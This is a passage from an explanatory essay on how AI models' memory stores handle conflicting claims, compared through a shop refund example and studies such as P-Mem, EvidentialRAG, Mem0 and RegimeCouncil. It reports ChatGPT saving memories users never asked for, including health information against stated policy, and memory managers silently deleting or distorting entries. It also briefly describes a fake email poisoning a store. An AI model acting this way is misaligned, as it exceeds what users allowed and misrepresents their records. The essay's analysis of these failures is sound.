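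The 96 per cent figure doesn't measure how many users welcomed these saves or objected to them. Some may have seen that ChatGPT had saved something and been glad of it. Others clearly disliked it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Only update memory when explicitly asked to do so*, one user asks for a choice before each save instead of having to delete the entry afterwards. The study does show that very little of the store came from explicit requests. Yet OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has "explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. Anyone who relied on that description would have misunderstood what was in their store.

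Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. They measured this by word overlap. On average, 84 per cent of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. When the team compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47 per cent. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a longer text will contain more of any entry's words. An entry can also share many words with its source and still be false. "Refunds within 14 days" would match the manager's email closely but could be wrong for every full-price coat in the shop.

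In a second, more informative test, the team had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge how well each user's history supported each entry. It rated 77 per cent of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some of the low ratings were probably too low, because GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded.

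These ratings support updating first, because an approval step would have made the average user read 32 proposals to stop about three weakly supported or unsupported ones. But the judge compared entries only with what users had written, so the ratings don't show whether an entry was true or still current, or whether the user wanted ChatGPT to keep it.

An accurate entry can still be unwelcome. GPT-4o labelled 35 per cent of the participants as having health information in their memories, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save such information unprompted. Undo is a weak remedy here because ChatGPT may already have used the entry by the time the user finds it. The study covers the older saved memories, so its figures may not apply to the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026.

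### A proposal to require inspectable memory by law

At present, companies decide how much of the memory store to show. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, argue that regulators should set some of the requirements. They studied 22 AI agents and identified six interface features that the law could require, including memory that users can inspect and edit. There are precedents for such rules, such as the requirement in the US, UK, EU and Canada that marketing emails include a one-click way to unsubscribe. The researchers also suggest regulating the number of clicks needed to reach the memory, so that developers can't hide it deep in a settings menu.

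Feng and colleagues argue that a law could still be needed even though the main assistants already offer some version of this, because developers could later remove such features for convenience, under market pressure, or after an experiment on users favoured a version without them. But they also recommend starting with the features that companies have the least reason to build voluntarily. By that test, a basic list of memories should not come first. A rule would change more if it required a complete list, a version history, and a notice of what changed.

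Regulators would also have to define "inspectable", because a summary that omits some of what the assistant can use might satisfy a loosely worded rule. The researchers propose that independent evaluators check whether required features work as expected. For memory, an evaluator could delete an entry and test whether the assistant still acts on it.

### The objection that users seldom look

Critics of updating first expect most users never to open the memory list, so that the right to inspect it is of little use to them and they discover a wrong entry only after it has caused trouble. OpenAI's account of its older system gives these critics some support. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company as admitting that saved memories "often became stale and relied on users to manually manage updates", and that they could contradict one another. This suggests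 that many users did not keep the list in order, though it doesn't show how often they opened it. At the shop, the manager might first hear of the 14-day rule from an angry customer, or might never hear of it if the customer accepts the refusal and shops elsewhere.

Supporters can reply that approving changes also takes attention, at a time when the user may have little reason to care. A proposed change to the refund rule is one more item in the manager's queue on Monday, but the manager has much more interest in it when the assistant is about to use it to turn a customer away. A system could therefore show an entry when it affects an answer, as ChatGPT's Sources list partly does.

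That works best when the person who owns the memory also reads the answers. In the shop, the customer reads the answer, but only the manager would know it was wrong. The assistant could instead send her a short daily list of recently changed entries that had already affected answers to customers. She would then have far fewer than 100 changes to read each month.

The system could also separate changing an entry from acting on it outside the store. It could replace 30 with 14 at once but hold the email to customers until the manager had seen the change, much as the Apache project tightens its rules before a release. This would prevent the mistake that is hardest to undo. It would not help the customer with the coat if he asked about a refund an hour after her email arrived, because he would be refused before the daily list reached her.

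## Third position: the system keeps both claims and reports the conflict when asked

People who favour keeping both claims would have the assistant store "14 days" next to "30 days", each with its source, and do nothing more until a question depends on which is right. The manager's email may arrive on a day when nobody wants to return anything. Asking her first would interrupt her anyway, and updating at once would put 14 days into force that day. If the assistant keeps both claims and no such question comes, nobody has to spend time on the conflict.

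The conflict is also useful information. If the system stores only one of the two periods, staff can't tell that the shop's policy page differs from what its manager says. Choosing one early may also mean choosing arbitrarily. *On the Data Complexity of Consistent Query Answering* (2012) points out that cleaning up inconsistent data forces arbitrary choices, because there are generally many ways to make it consistent.

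### Told true, told false, both or neither

The philosopher Nuel Belnap worked out a logic for this situation in *How a computer should think* (1977). He imagined a computer that collects information from several sources, which may contradict one another, and answers questions from it. For each statement, the computer keeps track of whether any source has asserted it and whether any has denied it. That gives four possible values. In the shop's case, if the email covers all purchases, they look like this:

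| Value | What the sources have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Told true | At least one asserts it, none denies it | A customer can return a coat after 10 days |
| Told false | At least one denies it, none asserts it | A customer can return a coat after 40 days |
| Told both | At least one asserts it and at least one denies it | A customer can return a coat after 20 days |
| Told neither | None asserts or denies it | A customer can return a coat without a receipt |

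These values describe what the computer has been told rather than what the shop actually does, so "both" means that one source implies the shop accepts the coat and another implies it doesn't. A machine with several sources should report "both" because a plain yes or no would hide the conflict. An assistant might reply "I'm not sure" whether the value is "both" or "neither", but the remedies differ. Somebody has to choose between the two existing rules that apply to the coat, while the "neither" about receipts can only be resolved by supplying a rule.

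Belnap needed a new logic because in classical logic a single contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the system stores both "the refund period is 30 days" and "the refund period is not 30 days". The first statement implies "either the refund period is 30 days or coats are free", because an either-or statement is true if one half is true. The second statement rules out the first half, so coats must be free. The same steps would prove any other statement. This argument fails in Belnap's logic because a source's denial of a statement doesn't rule it out.

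Language models don't answer questions by formal proof, so contradictory records won't lead them to accept arbitrary conclusions. But Belnap's four values (true, false, both and neither) are still a sensible minimum for a store to record. Many current systems could not distinguish "both", where sources conflict, from "neither", where there is no information.

Four values are not enough when such computers report to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a computer that receives one report that a statement is true only, and another that it is both true and false. Reducing this to "both" would lose information, so the receiving computer needs 16 values, one for every combination of the original four. An assistant that gets its facts from other AI agents has a similar problem, and the practical solution is for those agents to pass on their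 sources along with their verdicts. *Processing Information from a Set of Sources*, by Avron, Ben-Naim and Konikowska, extends the idea differently, by letting sources make compound statements, such as "refunds are in cash or store credit", without specifying which half is true.

### Keeping rival assumptions side by side

The value "both" shows that sources disagree about one statement, but not what else depends on each side. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that tracks those dependencies. De Kleer had worked on software for finding faults in electronic circuits. It predicted a circuit's behaviour on the assumption that each component worked. In a faulty circuit the predictions eventually contradicted each other, and the software had to hold them all at the same time to find the fault. Doyle's truth maintenance system could not do this because it allowed only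 one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

De Kleer's system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. For the shop, P is the assumption that the policy page governs refunds, and E is the assumption that the email does.

| Statement | Holds under |
|---|---|
| The refund period is 30 days | P |
| The refund period is 14 days | E |
| The template's "a month to change your mind" is right | P |
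| A customer can return a coat after 10 days | P, and separately E |
| The shop opens at nine | No assumption needed |

Since P and E cannot both hold, the system records the pair as a "nogood", a combination to avoid. It can still draw conclusions from either assumption on its own. De Kleer criticizes earlier systems for "overzealous contradiction avoidance", because they would work on one side of a contradiction and neglect the other. He also notes that few programs would deduce everything from a contradiction, and that conclusions unaffected by it are still useful. The difficulty is identifying those conclusions, which labels reduce to a simple check. The opening hours, for example, depend on neither P nor E, so the refund dispute doesn't affect them.

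The labels also show what to change once the manager decides. If she confirms that the email governs, everything that holds only under P has to be removed, including the wording of the template. But the labels, like Doyle's justifications, depend on an exact record of how the program reached each conclusion, so an assistant built on a language model could only estimate them.

### Which answers survive every repair

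*Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) defines which answers are reliable when a database's contents break its own rules. A *repair* is a version of the database that obeys the rules and differs from the original as little as possible. An answer is *consistent* if every repair gives it, so a conflict matters to a question only when different repairs give different answers.

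*Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* (Wijsen, 2019) illustrates this with a table of suppliers. Jones of Paris appears twice under one supplier number, once with a status of 10 and once with 15, although each number should appear only once. Smith has a status of 20. Deleting either of Jones's rows repairs the table. "Jones has status 10" is not a consistent answer, because it is false in one of the repairs. "Jones has a lower status than Smith" is true in both, so the database can give that answer even if nobody knows which row is right.

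The shop's rule allows only one refund period, so one minimal repair keeps 30 days and the other keeps 14.

| Customer asks after | If the period is 30 days | If the period is 14 days | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| 20 days | Allowed | Refused | None |
| 40 days | Refused | Refused | No |

The assistant therefore needs to mention the conflict only for returns between day 15 and day 30. A customer who wants to return a coat on day 10 gains nothing from hearing about it. If a customer asks before buying how long they would have to return it, the assistant can give a true and useful answer, "at least 14 days".

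But sometimes the question to test is different from the literal one. A customer who asks on day 10 whether he can still return the coat may plan to bring it in the following week. "Yes" is correct that day, but he also needs to know that he can rely on that answer only until day 14.

Repairs also use only what people wrote, so neither one contains the exception for sale items that the manager may have had in mind. That does no harm here, because with the exception every purchase would still have a return window of either 14 or 30 days, so the answers for day 10 and day 40 stay the same. The method keeps the shop from picking the wrong claim, but it doesn't help if both claims are wrong. If the manager had meant to type "40 days", the assistant would confidently refuse a return on day 35 that she wanted to accept.

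A shop can leave fewer cases undetermined by ranking its sources. Wijsen describes *prioritized repairs*, in which some records outrank others that they conflict with. If published pages outrank emails, only the 30-day repair is left, and the customer on day 20 gets a plain yes. But the system then settles the conflict by rule, without the manager, and each rule the shop adds brings it closer to letting the system decide.

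### A memory that can hold a conflict open

*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes P-Mem, a memory system that settles most changes when they arrive but can leave some open. A language model compares each new fact with the current value and chooses one of six operations. Usually it makes the new value current and keeps the old one, marked as superseded. If nothing indicates which value should take precedence, as when two messages name different rooms for the same meeting, it marks the value as contested. The system then keeps using the earlier claim provisionally, with a flag, and stores the rival claim beside it until later evidence resolves the conflict.

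To test this, the researchers wrote 140 cases in which two reports put the same object in different places, with no sign of which report was newer or more authoritative. In each case, eight unrelated updates followed, and then a check established where the object was.

| System | Before the check | Correct answers after the check |
|---|---|---|
| P-Mem | Flagged the conflict in 100% of cases | 97.9% |
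| Plain store that keeps every record | Noticed the conflict in 96.4% | 57.1% |
| Graphiti, which settles conflicts by date | Kept both reports valid in 10.7% | 39.3% |

The plain store revealed the conflict almost as well as P-Mem did, because it had kept everything. It did worse after the check, when the model had to work out from the raw records, for each new question, which report the check had confirmed. P-Mem's main advantage here was that it recorded the decision once somebody had the evidence to make it.

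P-Mem can also return to a claim it had replaced. In one of Qin and Lu's examples, a client's budget changes from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user says the $50,000 was a mistake without repeating the original figure. In 140 such tests, P-Mem restored the original value every time it had accepted the error. It never restored the value when the researchers made it delete old values. Graphiti still had the original value in every store but never restored it either, because it had no operation for doing so. A system that keeps both claims therefore also has to record which one replaced the other.

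The test used short template sentences and a small model of 4 billion parameters. Elsewhere in the study, nearly every new fact replaced an old one, so there is little evidence of how often P-Mem would recognize an unresolved conflict in ordinary use. In the shop example, the manager's email is newer than the policy page, so P-Mem could treat it as an update rather than a conflict and record 14 days as the current value. Qin and Lu acknowledge that the system doesn't weigh the authority of sources, so an untrusted message can replace a trusted value.

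P-Mem also has to recognize when two facts are about the same thing. When the researchers ran it on more natural conversations, with a larger model extracting the facts, it filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 headings, so most facts had a heading to themselves. If it filed one refund period under "refund period" and the other under "returns window", neither would look disputed.

### Answering, explaining or abstaining

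*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) handles the conflict when the system answers a question. It adds a step to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. Before the main model answers, a smaller one reads each of five passages, identifies which answer the passage supports, and scores how strongly. Different wordings of an answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", count as the same. A formula then combines the scores into an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. Below 0.35, the system answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains the disagreement. At 0.65 or above, it declines to give a definite answer and describes what further evidence it would need.

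If a passage gets a score of e for one answer and there are M possible answers, the system assigns e / (e + M) to that answer and leaves the rest unassigned. Suppose the policy page scores 8 for "30 days" and the email 8 for "14 days". With two possible answers, each passage assigns 0.8 to its own answer and leaves 0.2 unassigned. For two passages, the uncertainty is

U = h + λK

where h is the product of the unassigned shares, K is the total weight on incompatible pairs of answers, and λ sets how much of the conflict counts as uncertainty. Hossain and colleagues use a λ of 0.6. Here h is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and K is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so U is about 0.42 and the system explains the disagreement. If both passages supported 30 days, K would be 0 and U only 0.04, so it would answer. If neither mentioned refunds, U would be 1 and it would decline.

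One number covers both conflict and lack of evidence, so it can blur Belnap's distinction between "both" and "neither". Two passages that weakly support the same answer, each leaving 0.7 unassigned, give a U of 0.49. The system would then instruct the model to explain a disagreement that doesn't exist.

The formula's result also depends on the order of the passages, because the system adds them one at a time. Suppose the search also finds the reply template, with the same score of 8 for 30 days. If the template comes last, U falls to 0.22 and the system tells the customer "30 days" without mentioning the email. If the email comes last, U is 0.47 and the system tells him about both. If staff copied the template from the policy page, it shouldn't count as separate evidence, but the system treats all passages as equally reliable and can't discount copies. Hossain and colleagues name source credibility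 and provenance as future work.

They tested the system on questions whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory, taken from CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems. They compared it with plain RAG and with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of the retrieved passages and tries to fix poor results.

| System | Reported the disagreement | Made an unsupported or false claim | Abstained |
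|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 12.1% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG | 35.2% | 45.3% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 51.2% | 34.8% | 39.2% |

The first measure is called "conflict resolution", but an answer counts if it acknowledges the disagreement, summarizes the competing claims and doesn't commit to one. EvidentialRAG did this much more often than the others but still failed in nearly half of the conflicts.

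Some of its advantage could come from abstaining more. But it abstained on only 5.2 per cent of a separate set of questions without conflicts, against 12.5 per cent for Corrective RAG, so it doesn't refuse indiscriminately. It was about as accurate as Corrective RAG on ordinary questions and took 2.1 seconds per question, against 1.2 for plain RAG. The evidence justified only 72.5 per cent of its hedges and refusals. All the systems used Llama 3 models from 2024. Another language model graded most of the answers, and people checked a sample of 200.

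### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also publish general rules on how their models should express doubt. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The document ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a hedge on day 10 makes a good answer slightly worse, while a confident guess on day 20 risks the worst outcome. On disputed topics, the model should describe the significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its support.

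Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should give balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it.

Both documents are about what a model does with the information it has. In tests by Yang and colleagues, some memory systems often gave the model only part of a conflict. A rule about honest answers can't make a model report a claim it never received. A model that receives both claims must still notice that they conflict, which is far from certain.

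### When the claims are not equally good

Critics of keeping both claims worry about *false balance*, or presenting two claims as equally well supported when they are not. If an assistant told users that "sources disagree" about which series the manga artist in the *MindMemOS* example created, it wouldn't hide the true entry, but it would leave them worse informed than a plain correct answer would.

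Belnap's values are open to this objection because they don't count or weigh sources. One denial changes "told true" to "told both", whether one source made the original claim or a thousand did. Repairs have the same weakness unless somebody ranks the records. An attacker could exploit this by sending the shop a fake email that reads "no refunds". If the assistant gave the email equal standing, it could no longer give a definite answer about any refund within 30 days, even for a return on day 10.

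The remedy is to show how well supported each claim is. Staff learn much more from "Our policy page gives 30 days, but an unsigned message gives 14" than from "our sources disagree". If one claim has almost no support, the system should answer with the other and keep the weak claim in the record. This requires the system to judge sources, which supporters of keeping both had hoped to avoid, but staff can check the judgement because the system keeps both claims.

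### When conflicts pile up

Each independent conflict between two claims doubles the number of possible repairs, so ten conflicts give 1,024 repairs and 20 give more than a million. The number of combinations in De Kleer's system can grow just as fast, up to 2ⁿ for n assumptions. Software can sometimes avoid going through them all. Wijsen explains that some questions can be rewritten as one ordinary database query that returns only the consistent answers. For others, including some that look simple, no known method stays fast as the database grows.

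A question about one coat usually involves only one or two conflicts, so computing time is unlikely to be the shop's main problem. People will lose patience sooner. If staff hear that the records conflict every time they ask a question, they will stop asking, and customers may trust the shop less.

Most contradictions don't need to stay open. When a project deadline moves, the system can keep the old date in the history and leave it out of the answer. Qin and Lu's rule of marking a value as contested only when nothing indicates which claim takes precedence would keep the list of open conflicts short. The system could also ask the manager about a conflict the first time it affects an answer. When the first customer asks about a return on day 20, the system would ask her once, and her reply would settle every later case. This is close to asking first, except that she never hears about conflicts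 that don't affect an answer.

Keeping old claims also conflicts with requests to delete them. A user who asks an assistant to forget a former address wants it erased, not marked as superseded. Qin and Lu acknowledge that their system would need a separate way to erase an entry, along with its record in the search index and any values derived from it.

### When an action cannot wait

The customer on day 20 wants to know whether to take the bus into town with his coat. The assistant can tell him that the policy page gives 30 days and that a later message may have shortened this, but he can't find out which limit applies, and the manager may not reply until the next day.

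The idea of repairs helps here too, because the assistant can look for an action that is acceptable under either rule. It could record that the customer asked on day 20, invite him to leave the coat at the shop, and hold the payment until the manager answers. He then gets his money if the period is 30 days, or his coat back if it is 14. Without a record of the date, he could lose the refund under either rule if the manager replies after day 30.

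Sometimes there is no such middle course. An assistant that processes refunds by itself at night has to pay or refuse, so it needs a default that treats every customer the same until somebody settles the conflict. P-Mem's default is the earlier claim. That suits the shop, because wrongly paying a refund costs it the price of a coat, while wrongly refusing one breaks a published promise. But in a clinic where an old record lists no allergies and a new note lists a penicillin allergy, the same default could kill a patient. The safer default is the claim that would do less harm if wrong, whether it is older or newer.

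## Fourth position: the system decides most conflicts by itself

An assistant that processes refunds at night needs a default for conflicts that nobody has settled. People who favour automatic decisions would have the assistant use such defaults nearly all the time and rarely contact the manager.

### The argument from scarce attention

A store of entries can easily take more time to maintain than anyone has. If the shop's assistant drafts 20 changes a day and the manager spends 30 seconds on each, she spends about 60 hours a year approving them. Looking for conflicts herself would be impractical, because any entry might contradict any other, and n entries form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 entries.

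How much there is to read depends on the design. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested memory systems on conversations that averaged 26,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. One system, Zep, stored more than 600,000 tokens per conversation. Mem0, the researchers' own product, stored about 7,000, which a person could read in half an hour. The ChatGPT users whose records Dash and colleagues examined had even smaller stores, with about 32 entries each. The argument is therefore stronger for a company's knowledge base than for one person's list of preferences.

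Many conflicts also need no thought. Asking the manager about a supplier's new phone number would only waste their time, and people use assistants partly to have fewer such questions to deal with. Du writes that a personal scheduler should never have to ask for a user's birthday twice. This argument is about what assistants are for and doesn't show how many questions people would tolerate to avoid a wrong entry.

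### Deciding without hiding the decision

The manager's limited attention is a reason to ask her fewer questions, but not to hide the answers the system chose. The assistant could apply the 30-day rule without consulting her and still record that an email gave 14 days, which rule it used to choose between them, and when it chose. The second position would notify her of every change, while here she would learn about routine decisions only if she checked the record.

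Logging a conflict is barely better than resolving it silently if nobody knows about the log. When a staff member asks about refunds, the assistant could add one line to its answer: "I used the 30 days on our policy page, but a later email mentions 14." This tells them about the conflict without asking them to settle it.

To do this, the system has to keep the claim it rejected. Chhikara and colleagues describe two versions of Mem0. The basic version deletes an entry that new information contradicts. The other version stores facts as links between people, places and things, and marks an outdated link as invalid without removing it. Unless the developer keeps a separate log, only the second version could later show the manager the rejected claim.

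### How an automatic memory manager works

Developers add Mem0 to an assistant so that it can remember earlier conversations. In the 2025 design, a language model first reads the latest pair of messages, together with a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and extracts facts worth keeping. For each fact, the system then finds the ten most similar entries in the store. The model compares them with the new fact and chooses one of four operations:

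- add the fact as a new entry
- update an existing entry with the extra information
- delete an entry that the fact contradicts
- do nothing.

Suppose the manager wrote "14 days" in reply to a colleague who had asked about the summer sale a week earlier. If the colleague's question is no longer among the recent messages and the summary doesn't mention it, the model will probably extract "The refund period is 14 days". The summer sale condition is then lost before the system compares anything. The search finds "Refunds within 30 days", and the model updates it to "Refunds within 14 days". This update is reasonable given what the model received, but the shop now has a 14-day limit on full-price coats that the manager never intended.

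Even if she had written "14 days for sale items", a system might delete the 30-day rule and keep only the period for sale items. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar error in a test conversation. The system had recorded that a woman called Joanna was allergic to most reptiles and to animals with fur. When she later mentioned being allergic to turtles and cockroaches, the memory manager treated the more specific statement as a contradiction. It deleted the general entry, along with one about how peaceful she finds turtles, and recorded only the two new allergies.

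Yan and colleagues gave the model instructions adapted partly from Mem0's, and these make such errors more likely. Under them, the model must delete an entry if a new fact contradicts it, and none of the four operations lets it mark a case as unclear. In the example of a deletion, the model removes "Loves cheese pizza" after receiving "Dislikes cheese pizza", but doesn't add the dislike. A model that followed this example closely would leave the shop with no recorded refund period.

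Yan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the memory manager, rewarding it when a second model used the resulting store to answer a question correctly. They also trained the second model. After training on 152 questions, a judging model accepted 62.7 per cent of the system's answers, compared with 45.7 per cent for Mem0 on the same base model. Some of that gain came from training the answering model, not from better decisions about the store.

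After training, the manager merged Joanna's allergies into one entry instead of deleting the old one. The researchers present this as a success, but the merged entry says that she is allergic to "most reptiles, including turtles and cockroaches". Cockroaches are insects, and Joanna never called them reptiles. The reward could not penalize this error unless a question happened to depend on it. It also could not teach the model what the shop's manager meant by an email, because the training questions had known answers.

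### Why Mem0 stopped overwriting entries

In April 2026, Mem0 dropped its update and delete operations. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that would have mattered later. The new version only adds facts, so if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay in the store.

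This resembles the third position, but Mem0's search still favors some entries over others. According to the company's migration guide, *Platform*, the search ranks current and relevant information higher but doesn't return the time signals that affected the ranking. A developer sees one combined score for each entry and can't tell how much its date counted. The assistant may still tell the customer "14 days" without mentioning the other rule.

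The ranking could also entrench whichever answer came first, because Mem0 ranks recently used entries higher and idle ones lower. If the assistant has been quoting the 30-day rule all month, the rule gains an advantage over the new email because customers kept asking about it.

Mem0 reports that its score on questions about changed facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory. It changed the search method at the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from keeping old entries. The new version keeps both conflicting entries, but it still handles conflicts badly. On BEAM, a test with a million tokens of history, Mem0 scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions, the lowest of ten categories, compared with 88.3 for following preferences.

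There is independent evidence that repeated rewriting does damage. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models turn past work into general lessons and continually revise them. One test used puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples.

| What the model could do with its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite entries in place | 43.2% |
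| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Editing did more harm than deletion here, perhaps because a badly edited lesson can still mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, so that it looked like a general rule. Editing could remove the sale-item exception in the same way. The study's memories were lessons about tasks, however, and editing may do less harm to facts about users or policies.

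Some developers try to prevent this with more careful instructions. *DyadMem* (2026) prompts the model to preserve conditions and exceptions that still hold, and *MemSkill* (2026) prompts it to prefer doing nothing over deleting when it is uncertain. Both instructions are sensible, but a model can't preserve a condition that an earlier step dropped, and it will hold back only if it detects that it is uncertain.

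### Rules for choosing a winner

Developers can also replace some of the model's judgement with a fixed rule. Du points out that such rules are predictable and easy to debug but take no account of context. Four are common, and each can pick the wrong claim:

| Rule: prefer the claim that is | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent | A supplier's new phone number | The assistant imports a three-year-old email today and treats it as new |
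| Most authoritative | A published price against a rumour | The manager changes a policy on Monday, but nobody edits the official page until Friday |
| Most frequent | One typing error among several independent records | Forty old replies repeat "30 days", all copied from one page, and outvote a real change |
| Most confident | A sharp scan of a page against a blurred scan of the same page | A sharp scan of last year's policy beats a blurred scan of this year's |

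The first rule is widespread. A prompt in *ExpHarness* (2026) tells the model to delete the older of two directly conflicting memories, and in an example in *AtomMem* (2026) the model deletes an entry about someone's partner because another entry is more recent. The rule works well when the order is clear and the newest record is the valid one. *RegimeCouncil* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 68 questions whose records carried serial numbers. GPT-4o answered 55.9 per cent correctly when told that higher numbers were newer, compared with 19.1 per cent when told only to answer from the records.

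Combining rules avoids some of the failures. The manager could decide that published pages outrank emails and that newer pages outrank older ones. She would then make one decision instead of hundreds, and the assistant would apply a policy she had chosen.

But like a database repair, a rule that chooses between conflicting claims can only choose one that somebody made, so all four rules would miss an unwritten exception for sale items.

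### Whether new information should always win

Philosophers and logicians studied this choice long before assistants had memories. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief revision, now called AGM after their initials. It describes how a consistent set of beliefs should change when a new statement contradicts it. The revised set must include the new statement, must be consistent (unless the new statement contradicts itself), and should give up no more of the old beliefs than necessary. If the shop learns that the refund period is 14 days for everything, it drops the 30-day rule and keeps its opening hours. If the shop could resolve a contradiction by dropping any of several old beliefs, the choice depends on how firmly it holds each one.

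AGM thus gives priority to new information, which makes sense if the system has already decided to trust it. But if the same requirement applied to everything the shop received, the shop would have to accept a fake email that reads "no refunds". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others developed *non-prioritised* revision, which drops the requirement. In one version, the system tests whether a statement is credible before accepting it. In another, it adds the new statement to its old beliefs and may then give up either the new statement or some of the old beliefs.

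The 2026 paper *Is Agent Memory a Database?* makes revision one of four basic operations in the design of AI memory, along with taking in, forgetting and retrieving information. Non-prioritised revision seems the better model for an assistant that reads email from strangers. But both kinds of theory start from a clear statement, and "14 days" isn't one until somebody decides which purchases it covers.

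### RegimeCouncil and how far a mistake spreads

Sometimes the system learns that an entry is wrong only when an answer based on it fails. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant quoted an old delivery charge. The shop may have changed only that charge, in which case the assistant would lose good information if it stopped relying on every price. But the shop may also have replaced its whole price list, and then the assistant will quote other outdated prices if it corrects only the delivery charge.

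Kang and colleagues built RegimeCouncil to make this decision without asking the user. For each past question, it calculates

d = u(with memory) − u(without memory)

where u measures how good the answer was, from 0 to 1. If the stored entry led to a right answer and the model would have been wrong without it, d is 1. If the entry was out of date and spoiled an answer that would have been right, d is −1. To get both scores, the system can generate a second answer in the background and check it against the same feedback.

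Two simple procedures then recommend whether to use the stored entry. The *local* one recommends using it if d was positive in the latest result for that fact. The *global* one recommends using it if the last 32 results for all facts add up to a positive total. When they disagree, RegimeCouncil follows the local recommendation unless the global one would have scored better over the last eight results. One wrong delivery charge therefore affects only that charge at first. If other prices start to fail too, the system can also stop using stored prices it hasn't yet tested.

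The researchers ran 33,792 simulated questions in 30 settings. RegimeCouncil beat the better of the two procedures in every setting. Where the two disagreed, its accuracy was typically about 7 percentage points higher. Over all questions in the main tests, the gain was about 2 points. It also did well when groups of facts went out of date together. In one such test it was right in 94.2 per cent of the disagreements, against 66.3 per cent for a simpler method that consulted other facts only if the one in question had no clear result of its own.

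RegimeCouncil can answer the customer at once because it doesn't stop to ask. The decision takes about two millionths of a second and adds no call to the language model before the reply. The manager also doesn't have to confirm every price after a single complaint. But Kang and colleagues compared the system only with other automatic methods. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether occasionally asking the user would have produced better answers.

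The method also can learn only after somebody has received a bad answer. With a pool of 16 facts, the standard version fell behind the better fixed procedure once feedback arrived eight or more questions late. A variant that uses the global recommendation when a fact has no clear result stayed ahead at every delay tested. When the store was refreshed quickly enough, always trusting the stored entry was 93.0 per cent accurate, slightly better than either version.

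For refunds, RegimeCouncil would also rarely get feedback about wrongful payments, since customers have no reason to report them. Even when a customer complains about a refused refund, it decides only whether to use the 14-day entry, so someone still has to find out the actual refund period.

### When the system should decide alone

The supplier's phone number is close to an ideal case for letting the system decide. A wrong number does little harm, the next person to call will notice, and the supplier is the obvious authority on its own number. Asking the manager would add nothing, since she would have to call the supplier to find out.

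The refund rule is a poor case for automatic resolution, even though it also has a clear authority. The manager can set the period, but the assistant doesn't know what she decided. Mistakes cost money or break a promise, and many will never be noticed. The stakes can also vary among the facts one assistant stores. An assistant that plans meals, for example, needs to treat a dislike of mushrooms differently from a nut allergy.

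Critics object that people can't contest a decision they never see. The customer with the coat could argue that the manager's email covered only sale items, but not if he has never heard of the email. To him, the refusal looks like ordinary shop policy, and the manager may not know that it happened.

Supporters can answer that the system should reopen a decision as soon as anyone disputes it. If the customer replies that the website promises 30 days, the assistant could retrieve both claims and pass the case to staff. This would protect customers who have read the policy page, but others would have no reason to question the refusal and would keep the coat.

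## Whether systems can tell that there is something to show

If a shop's policy page and its manager's email disagree, the shop depends on its assistant to notice, because a customer who has never read the page won't dispute a refusal. A system must notice a conflict before it can ask about it, point it out or report it later. Even a system that settles most conflicts itself must notice them to log them or pass on the unusual ones, and only a fully automated system that keeps no record could do without noticing them.

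Noticing disagreement or uncertainty takes several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. It has to detect that "30 days" and "14 days" can't both apply to the same coat. It then has to work out whether the email replaces the rule, adds an exception or contains a mistake, and report the conflict in its answer. It also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. In tests, models detect conflicts well when they are given both texts, but do much worse at the rest.

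### Detecting a conflict

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested detection on its own. They gave a model a claim and several documents, and the model labelled each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A conflict exists if at least one document supports the claim and at least one contradicts it. The model labelled the documents one at a time, because models that receive them all together tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

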